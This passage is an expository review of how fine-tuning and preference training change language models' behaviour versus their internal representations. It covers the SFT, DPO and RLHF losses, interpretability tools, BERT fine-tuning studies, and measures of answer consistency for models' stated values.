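# Can fine-tuning strengthen priors without establishing stable internal representations? Behaviour and internal structure in trained language models

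## What does fine-tuning do to a language model?

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. In a language model, it turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuned models often answer more uniformly than the models they came from. Training may have changed what the network represents internally, or it may only have changed how likely the network is to give answers it could already give. It is often impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

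### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible outputs for each input. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout a huge collection of text, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model.

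Most current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), which every layer updates. These vectors are the model's activations. One part of each layer, called attention, gathers information from other tokens. For example, the nearby word "river" helps to clarify the meaning of "bank" (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). A second part then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, so the activation at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The last layer's activation determines the probabilities of the next token. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which in turn changes its activations.

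A base model that receives a question may well continue with three more questions, since plenty of web pages look like that. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

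θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt and y for its example answer. y_t is the answer's t-th token, and y_<t is the part of the answer before it. The policy π_θ gives the probability of that token, and 𝔼 takes the average over the dataset 𝒟. The loss is therefore the negative log-probability of the example answer, averaged over the dataset. A token with a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to an answer's loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss on ordinary text, so SFT mainly changes the data.

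Example answers are expensive to write, and people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to compose a good one. Preference training uses such choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model first learns to predict which answers people prefer, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model so that the answers it generates score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the same objective but needs neither the reward model nor the freshly generated answers. It works on a fixed set of answer pairs:

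$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(a)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}$$

For each prompt x, the subscript w marks the preferred answer and l the rejected one. The policy π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts. The function σ(z) = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. For any answer a, the fraction inside Δ(a) measures how much likelier that answer has become since training began, and Δ(a) is the logarithm of that fraction.

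This loss depends only on the difference between its two logarithms. At the start the model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. It falls by the same amount if the probability of the preferred answer stays the same and that of the rejected one drops to a quarter of its former value. Rafailov and colleagues show that the training signal is largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round, and that a simpler version without this weighting can make the model's text degenerate.

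These stages use far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu gives the figures for InstructGPT, an early assistant model that OpenAI trained with SFT and RLHF. For the largest models, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) and reinforcement learning took 60, while pretraining GPT-3, the base model, took 3,640. Together the two stages took less than two per cent of the computation used for pretraining, not counting the cost of the human labels. They still had a large effect on behaviour. The human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

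When a program can check the answer, reinforcement learning does not need human judges. In the standard case, a mathematics problem with a known solution, the model writes out an attempt, a rule compares the final answer with the solution, and training makes successful attempts more probable. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, alongside RLHF among current techniques. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model produces a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's score depends on how it compares with the others. According to Türkoğlu, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way without any SFT beforehand, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition during training. Developers now typically combine SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, according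 to *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data.

Many fine-tuning experiments use a low-rank adapter (LoRA) to save memory. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to some of the weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts how the weights can change, but activations can still change in every layer that has an adapter and in the layers after it.

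### What the losses leave open

The SFT and DPO losses are computed from output probabilities and include no terms for activations. Two networks that give the same probabilities to the same answers therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. DPO's reference model doesn't change this, because it also enters the loss only through its output probabilities. The optimiser starts from the base model's weights, which presumably favours solutions that build on the base model's existing structure, but researchers have to examine the trained model's internals to find out how much.

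Rafailov and colleagues open their paper with an example that illustrates the gap between behaviour and internal structure, though they use it for another purpose. Suppose half of all people believe some misconception. A good model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Preference training can make the model assert it less often. Afterwards, the network may still represent the misconception and merely give it a low probability as an answer, or it may represent the subject differently than before. The loss is the same in both cases if the output probabilities are the same.

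Barez and colleagues write that people design the procedure by which a model learns but do not specify what it learns. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that most research on fine-tuning treats the model as a black box and evaluates only its answers. Those evaluations can still give hints. Türkoğlu cites an experiment in which training on selected conversations raised a model's score on a conversation test judged by GPT-4, while its score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge hardly changed. The training seems to have changed the model's manner and not its knowledge. But the multiple-choice test also measures only output, and a network could reorganise a good deal internally without its score changing.

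### Four ways of looking inside

The evidence about internal change comes mainly from four tools.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. The model stays fixed during this training. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, whether or not the model uses that information.

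In a causal intervention, a researcher changes an activation while the model is running and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The researcher may copy in an activation from another input (patching), add a chosen vector (steering) or remove a component (ablation).

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, in the hope that each feature will stand for something a person can recognise.

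Model diffing compares the internals of two models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version. Researchers often train one dictionary on both models and look for features active in only one. They then have to test these features, because a feature can look new when its direction has only rotated.

Du and colleagues use patching to study factual knowledge. They take a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one that differs only in its subject, "The city of Seattle is in France", and ask the model to label each as true or false. They run the model on the true statement and store the activation of every token at every layer. Then they run it on the false statement, replace a single activation with the stored one, and record the log ratio of the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". A large rise means that the activation at that token and layer carries information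 the verdict depends on. Repeating this for each token and layer produces a map of where this information is located, which can be compared between a base model and its fine-tuned versions.

Their probe for truth is even simpler. They average the activations of true statements and false statements separately, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new statement's position along it indicates whether the model treats the statement as true. Adding this direction to an activation is also a way to intervene on the model.

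### The question in BERT, around 2020

Before chat assistants existed, researchers studied BERT to learn what fine-tuning does to a network's internals. BERT is a Google model that learned by filling in masked words. Its users then fine-tuned it on one labelled task at a time, adding a small new output layer for the task. BERT does not hold conversations, and these researchers did not train it on preferences, but their methods have held up better than the model.

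In the main study, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 12-layer BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), finding the answer to a question in a passage (the SQuAD dataset), and marking the grammatical links between words (dependency parsing). Earlier work had shown that results suffer if the network below the output layer stays frozen, so fine-tuning had to be changing something there.

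Fine-tuning BERT removed little of the linguistic information that probes can read. Merchant and colleagues trained probes to read eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and which words refer to the same thing. After fine-tuning, the probes' scores fell by at most 2.9 points out of 100, whereas probes on a network with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below those on the original BERT. They consider the falls comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, about 0.7 points, but several falls are plainly larger than that, so some information probably did become harder to read. Fine-tuning on dependency parsing raised the score for one kind of grammatical structure by more than four points.

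A probe detects only the property it was built for. For a broader view, the study took 5,000 tokens, measured how similar the activations of each pair were in the original model and in the fine-tuned model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. This compares how the activations are arranged relative to one another, so rotating the whole space would not count as a change. The MNLI model stayed close to the original even at its second-to-last layer, with a correlation of 0.84. The SQuAD model resembled the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model diverged from layer 4 or 5.

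Similarity scores cannot show whether a change matters for the task, so Merchant and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the lower layers frozen. On MNLI, accuracy held up until the freezing reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, performance dropped once three or fewer layers were free to change, and parsing suffered with fewer layers frozen. The parsing result is surprising because probes could already read a lot of grammar from the original BERT. Information that a probe can extract may still need considerable reworking before the network can use it for a task.

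The activations also changed far more on text from the fine-tuning task than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences, where the fine-tuned models stayed close to the original, so a comparison on general text alone would have understated the effect of training. A later study, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), applied probes during and after fine-tuning and added a method for analysing the geometry of the activations.

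Merchant and colleagues also considered an earlier finding. In behavioural tests, fine-tuned BERT models often ignored grammar and relied on shortcuts, such as judging that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. Probing showed that the grammatical information was still in the activations, which was evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning had erased it. The models apparently made little use of this information in their answers.

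## What is the difference between a stronger prior and a stable internal representation?

A fine-tuned model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten may have a stronger prior, a stable internal representation, or both. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to answers before the particular input or conversation has favoured one of them. If training has made one answer likely, separate samples will often agree. A stable internal representation is a pattern in the network's activations that carries information about the subject, helps to produce the answer, and keeps its content and effect across wordings, contexts and turns. A strong prior is a property of output probabilities alone, so it does not guarantee that such a pattern exists.

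### How preference training strengthens a prior

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reward r(x,y) scores answer y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π generates. It is zero when π and π_ref are the same and grows as they move apart. β sets how strongly moving away from the reference model is penalized, and is the same β as in the DPO loss.

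Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is a reweighted copy of the reference model:

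$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a recent version. Solving the formula for r and putting the result into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

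The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The prior is the reference model, meaning the model before preference training. exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the revised probabilities. Once developers release the trained model, however, every new conversation starts from π*, so the posterior from training becomes the prior for whatever the user types next.

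For example, the reference model might give the three possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first answer earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the first probability by e², about 7.39, and leaves the others unchanged. Dividing by Z, about 4.19, gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The chance that two independent samples agree, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, rises from 0.38 to about 0.78.

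Consistency across samples has doubled, but each sample is still drawn independently, now from a more lopsided distribution. Ten samples would all give the first answer only about 28% of the time. The two unrewarded answers also keep their old ratio of three to two. An answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand attempts would still appear less than once in a hundred, even if it were the only one rewarded. A smaller β makes the shift more extreme. At β = 0.1, the first answer in the example has a probability above 99.9%.

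The formula specifies the probability of each answer but not how the model produces it. Korbak and colleagues note that developers can approximate the same posterior without training, by changing how they sample from the original model. In the example, a program could accept the first answer whenever the original model produces it, accept either of the others with a probability of 0.135 (e⁻²), and otherwise sample again. The accepted answers would have the posterior probabilities of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, although the network's weights and activations would be unchanged. A network trained to the optimum would produce the same distribution from different weights, and a user who saw only the answers could not tell the two systems apart.

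Real training only approximates this optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to produce the target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses that case for rewards that mark an answer only as valid or invalid. It predicts that a small β can push training towards ever fewer valid answers instead of towards the reweighted copy, though it describes this prediction as qualitative. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. Supervised fine-tuning instead pulls the policy towards the distribution of the example answers. It can also strengthen a prior, for instance when most of the examples answer a question in the same way.

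### What would count as a representation

In machine learning, people often call any activation between input and output a representation. By that definition, every network has representations of everything, and asking whether fine-tuning creates a stable one makes little sense. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out a stricter definition from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which a representation has to help explain what the system does.

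Harding's example is a BERT model fine-tuned to judge grammar, which wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. This would require a pattern of activations that carries information about parts of speech, and the model would have to use that information to reach its verdict. It must also be possible for the pattern to represent a word's part of speech incorrectly. Harding calls these criteria Information, Use and Misrepresentation. She tests for the first with a probe, and for the other two with interventions that remove the information from the activations or correct it. If the explanation is right, changing the activation for "waltzes" from verb to noun should change the verdict.

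A stable representation needs somewhat more than this. Five properties matter here, and a network may have some without the others.

A stable internal representation should be readable, so that a researcher can recover its content from the activations. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes this as mutual information between the activations and the content, which means that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This condition is easy to meet. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink the printer had in stock.

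The model also has to use the content. Somebody who navigates by the map uses what it shows about the streets and nothing about the ink, so for Yetman the map represents only the streets. Researchers can test for use in a network by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes in the way the supposed content predicts. If the output only gets worse, the evidence is weaker, because damage to almost any activation could do that.

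The representation should be invariant to wording. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) includes this under coherence, one of its four standards for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so they should produce the same reading. Earlier probes for truth failed a simple version of this test. Herrmann and Levinstein report that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when the dataset included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in their training sentences but not elsewhere.

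Coherence also applies to related statements. If the activations mark "Paris is in France" as true, they should mark its negation as false, and the reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should fit the readings for its two halves. Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report what they call weak evidence against uniformity. In experiments they cite, the direction for truth differed between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. They treat all four standards as matters of degree.

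The remaining property is persistence, which means that the content should still be there, and still have its effect, later. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time but leave it out of their standards, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rational belief requires it. But a claim that fine-tuning has established something stable needs to include it. New evidence may still change the content, since a representation that never responded to evidence would be a poor model of belief.

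Harding ties representation to a particular task, while Yetman wants a representation to help explain behaviour across all the tasks to which its content is relevant, just as a map of Toronto helps with any route through the city. Yetman also rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion, because the same map can lead to consistent success or failure depending on how the traveller uses it. Yetman's broader task condition is the better guide to stability. A pattern that affects only one benchmark may satisfy Harding's criteria for that benchmark, but it gives little reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere.

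The interpretationist view in philosophy is a more basic objection to looking inside models at all. On this view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, along with suitable desires and some rationality, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this idea by giving models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models screened patients for kidney disease, played the deduction game Werewolf, and predicted the results of social science experiments. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number between 0 and 1, interpreted as a degree of belief, had to account for all 16.

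When Smolin and Wilder withheld a group of the most capable models' outputs and predicted them from the others, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models scored much lower. Success at this task is far stronger evidence of coherence than repeated agreement on a single question, because a preference for one phrase would not make a model's bets fit its stated probabilities. But the hidden number belongs to the statistical model that describes the answers. The network might contain a matching pattern, or several separate mechanisms whose outputs happen to agree. An interpretationist can accept either possibility and still say the language model has beliefs. Finding out what training did to the network requires examining its activations.

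### Values, beliefs and secret numbers

Persistence means different things for a belief and for a choice made during a conversation. A belief about geography or a preference for honesty is a standing disposition carried in the model's weights. A deployed model normally starts each conversation from the same weights, with no memory of earlier conversations. A researcher can therefore test the disposition by checking whether its content stays the same across separate conversations with different wordings and contexts.

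Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number and keep it secret. The weights do not change during the conversation, so they cannot store the choice. If the model has chosen a number, it must be stored in the activations of the conversation's tokens, which later tokens can access through attention, or in notes the model has written that are hidden from the user. A stable representation of the number would persist from turn to turn and control the answers to questions such as "Is it greater than five?".

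Consistency across samples doesn't show whether a model has a stable internal representation. A model that names seven in 90% of fresh conversations may only have a strong prior for seven, with no number stored in any of them. A model that does store a number might pick a different one each time, so its answers would vary across conversations but always agree within each one. Number-guessing games are a useful test because they can distinguish these two cases.

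States that arise during a conversation also make a model's standing states harder to measure. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case, then split the conversation into several continuations and elicited a belief separately in each. The beliefs changed appreciably as the reasoning went on. A probe or question late in a conversation may therefore pick up a conclusion the model has just reached, which a researcher could mistake for an effect of fine-tuning.

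### Four combinations of behaviour and internals

Behaviour and internal structure can each change or stay the same, which gives four possible outcomes of training.

| | Relevant internals unchanged | Relevant internals changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour unchanged** | Training has had no effect on this subject. | The network produces the same answers in a different way, or contains new information that its answers do not reveal. |
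| **Behaviour changed** | Shallow change: the same internal information now leads to different outputs. | Structural change: training has added, removed or reorganised information, features or mechanisms. |

"Unchanged" in the table refers to the information and mechanisms that bear on the subject in question, not to every activation. If a trained network gives different probabilities for the same input, some of its calculations must differ, at the latest in the final step. A model that represents a common misconception as before but repeats it less often has therefore undergone a shallow change, even though its last few layers compute something new. Whether a change counts as shallow also depends on where and how closely a researcher looks. A researcher who compares only the middle layers could call a change shallow even if training has rearranged the network near its output.

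A strengthened prior can occur in either box of the bottom row. Training might raise an answer's probability by adjusting the final layers or by reorganising how the network handles the whole subject, and the tilted formula describes both. A new stable representation requires a change in the internals. But a stable representation may already exist in the base model, with training changing only how readily the model acts on it. The existing mechanisms that fine-tuning reuses would be examples.

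### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes an actual case of the upper right box, in networks small enough for a person to see what every neuron does.

Each of their networks draws one image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and computes the pixel's colour, so the finished image shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose which to breed from, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them. Nobody set out to make a skull, and its ancestors drew symmetric shapes long before any of those shapes looked like a face.

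Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers without changing its computation. They then used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for training neural networks, to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce effectively identical images.

The two networks differ internally. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the SGD network, the two halves do not match until the output layer, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Gradually raising and lowering some individual weights in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth or makes one eye wink, and the image remains a skull. Doing the same in the SGD network produces distortions with no obvious meaning.

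Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The SGD network still looked more disorderly than the evolved one when Kumar and colleagues examined an alternative set of combinations of neurons, so the disorder doesn't seem to come only from viewing neurons individually. The difference also remained when they moved the weights in random directions. They chose the paper's examples to show both networks at their best, and they have published the full set. Both are toy networks, however, and the experiment doesn't show how common such a difference is in language models.

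Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three, although the numbers were the same. This is hard to explain if GPT-3 used a single procedure for adding. GPT-4 gets both right, and Kumar and colleagues say that the reason is unclear. Further training may have produced a single procedure, or it may have covered more cases with separate ones. The same two explanations could account for a gain in consistency across wordings.

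A network can also represent something but compute it piecemeal. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello, is an example. In one experiment that Yetman describes, researchers withheld a quarter of the game's possible continuations during training, and the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on the full game, so it could not have been looking up memorised sequences. Kumar and colleagues cite later work on the same model, which found that it tracks the board through a large collection of narrow rules, each tied to particular squares. Both findings can be true, since the activations contain the state of the board but no compact set of rules produces it.

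In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen and Marconato (2025) prove that, for a family of models that includes language models, a small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not guarantee similar representations. They also define another distance between distributions for which closeness does imply similarity. This matters for preference training because its penalty is a KL divergence between output distributions. Keeping the penalty small keeps the model's answers close to those of the reference model, but does not guarantee similar activations.

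The SGD skull network shows only that networks with the same output can differ internally. It started from random weights and had no connection with the network it copied. A fine-tuned language model starts from its predecessor's weights, so there is much less reason to expect an unrelated solution, and in the BERT experiments most of the linguistic information survived. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as cases where two networks agree on observed outputs but disagree under intervention. This suggests that researchers could tell such networks apart by changing something inside each one and comparing the effects.

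### When the prior overrides information in the model

The shallow case needs evidence that a network has information that its answers don't reflect. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for this evidence in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which is far smaller than today's leading models.

In one of their tasks, the model decodes a word by moving each letter one place back in the alphabet. Given "jogjefm", it correctly wrote out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then answered "infield", a more common word than the correct "infidel". The other tasks were counting identical letters, where the model favoured multiples of ten, and forming an acronym from the first letters of several words.

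To measure the prior separately, Zhang and colleagues asked the model to guess the decoded word before giving it the coded one. They recorded how strongly it favoured each possible first token. Then they gave it the real task and converted the activations at each layer directly into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. Most layers matched the prior on either all questions or none. The prior therefore seems to influence the computation at particular depths rather than evenly throughout the network.

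They next tried to reduce its influence, first by adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and then by fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. No answer in the test set appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model could not succeed on a sequence of 43 letters by having learned to say "43".

| Accuracy | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
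| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Best single layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The clearest evidence comes from the instruction, which changed no weights and contained no hint about how to count or form acronyms. Accuracy still roughly quadrupled on both tasks, so the model must already have had the ability, at least for the questions it got right only with the instruction. The instruction hardly helped on the cipher.

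The fine-tuning results are larger but harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign that training released knowledge the model already had, but the model saw between 2,000 and 8,000 training sequences 50 times each. Separating the answers rules out memorisation, but the model may still have learned a better general procedure for counting or decoding. They did find that fine-tuning helped less on two tasks where the prior should matter little, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. Fine-tuning also removed the peaks at multiples of ten from the counting results, and accuracy instead fell as the sequences grew longer. Both findings fit a weakened prior, so fine-tuning can apparently reduce a prior's influence as well as increase it.

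Probes did well when the same answers appeared in training and testing, but their accuracy fell to about 0% when the two sets shared no answers, so their earlier success came from memorisation by the probes. Two linear interventions that other researchers had developed to control a model's reliance on its prior also brought no significant improvement. The information about counts and acronyms therefore passes the use test for a representation, since the model can act on it when prompted. It fails the readability test, at least with a simple probe, and nobody has yet shown where in the network it is.

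## Does fine-tuning make a model's answers more consistent?

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more consistent in one respect and less consistent in another. For example, a model may give the same answer ten times to one prompt but a different answer when someone rewords it. Researchers use "consistency" for both kinds of agreement and several others, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing what they varied.

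### Five measures

Suppose a model answers yes to the question "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" A researcher can check that answer in at least five ways.

| Measure | What the researcher does | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Gives the identical prompt several times | Answers yes each time |
| Paraphrase | Asks "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" | Still answers yes |
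| Answer format | Reorders the options, or asks for an essay | Takes the same position |
| Transfer across tasks | Poses a related question or choice, such as whether euthanasia should be legal | Takes a position that fits the first |
| Self-report and action | Asks the model to describe its values, then gives it a case to decide | Decides as the description would suggest |

A strong prior is enough to make answers consistent on the first measure. But the formula for the best policy under preference training reweights the answers to each prompt separately, so it doesn't constrain how answers to different prompts relate.

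The usual losses have the same limitation. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning score each answer on its own, and no term in the loss compares it with the answer to a related prompt. The paper accepts that consistency across prompts may still emerge if the training data cover enough cases and the model is expressive enough, but argues that it is safer to train for consistency directly, with a second loss term that scores groups of answers together. The original term has to stay, because a model that gave the same answer to everything would get a perfect score on many consistency tests.

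### Repeating a question and rewording it

*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four fine-tuned chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one test, a psychological questionnaire, the models read 40 short portraits of people and rated on a six-point scale how much they resembled each person. In the other, they chose between two actions in each of 1,613 scenarios, with each action reflecting a different value. Every model answered every question ten times. The table shows the share of questions on which each model changed its answer at least once.

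| Model | Portraits | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |

After small changes to the prompts, only 20.51% of Mistral-7B's portrait ratings matched its earlier ones, close to the 17% that random ratings on a six-point scale would produce. The model still looks almost perfectly consistent when a prompt is repeated, because it gave the same answer all ten times to each altered prompt. The exact text of the prompt seems to have determined its ratings far more than the meaning did.

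GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every portrait but on none of the action scenarios. Du, Sun and colleagues suspect this is partly because the portraits allow six answers and the scenarios only two. Their measure is also strict. A model that gave one of two answers with a probability of 0.95 would still change its answer at least once in ten attempts on about 40% of questions.

None of these four was a base model, so the experiment cannot show what fine-tuning contributed. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared base models with fine-tuned ones, using models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi families that are old by now. They used GPT-4 to write questions on more than 300 controversial and uncontroversial topics. With paraphrases, and translations of many of the questions, the set has about 8,000 questions.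 For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probabilities that a model gave to the option letters. Their inconsistency score is 0 if these probabilities stay the same from question to question and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between two options.

The base models were more consistent than their fine-tuned versions, especially across related questions on one topic. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.19 within topics, compared with 0.12 for its base model and 0.29 for a group of 84 people. The fine-tuned model's scores also varied more, from 0 to 0.45, compared with 0.07 to 0.20 for the base model. The fine-tuned model was perfectly consistent on women's rights but scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, where the base model scored about 0.2. The base models were also more consistent across paraphrases, except for Llama 3, whose fine-tuned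 version was more consistent.

Moore and colleagues could not explain the difference, because the developers had not published their fine-tuning data. Part of it may be arithmetic. Their score compares probabilities, so a model with no view, which gave both options 50% under every wording, would count as perfectly consistent. Suppose a base model answers yes with a probability of 0.6 to one wording and 0.4 to another, and fine-tuning pushes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05. The chance that two samples from the same wording agree rises from 52% to 90.5%, while the chance that two samples from different wordings agree falls from 48% to 9.5%. Fine-tuning would only have exaggerated two slight leanings, but the model would seem much more consistent within each wording and much less consistent across wordings. The study did not test this explanation, but it would lead us to expect extreme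 scores like those of the fine-tuned Llama 3, which were close to zero on some topics and close to the maximum on others.

Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. A survey made up mostly of uncontroversial questions would therefore make a fine-tuned model look more consistent than it is.

### Changing the format of the answer

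If a model's answers express a view about the subject, they should not depend much on whether the model picks an option or writes an essay. Moore and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were usually somewhat less consistent when they wrote freely than when they chose from options. Two of the models were 27% and 57% more consistent across related questions in multiple choice, but Llama 2 showed a 20% difference in favour of free writing. Another language model classified the position each free answer took, which adds some noise.

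Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found that alignment training modestly improved the consistency of the values that models express. They compared the values that five models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, showed in short reactions and in long responses, and varied the number of arguments in the long responses. The values correlated weakly between short and long responses, and about as weakly between long responses with different numbers of arguments. For models of this size, a short questionnaire is therefore poor evidence about the values in a longer answer, though larger models may be more consistent.

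The order of the options can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. When Du, Sun and colleagues swapped the contents of the two options, Llama-3-8B kept only 33% of its choices between values and 36% of its choices between actions. Random guessing would have kept about half, which suggests that the model was partly choosing by position, and the study did find that it favoured the second option. Changing the labels from numbers to letters made little difference, with about 87% of its choices staying the same.

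### Carrying a preference over to related choices

A harder test is whether a model's choices are consistent across different decisions. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave models forced choices between pairs of outcomes. They reported that the choices fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a value on a single scale, and that this coherence increased with model size and capability.

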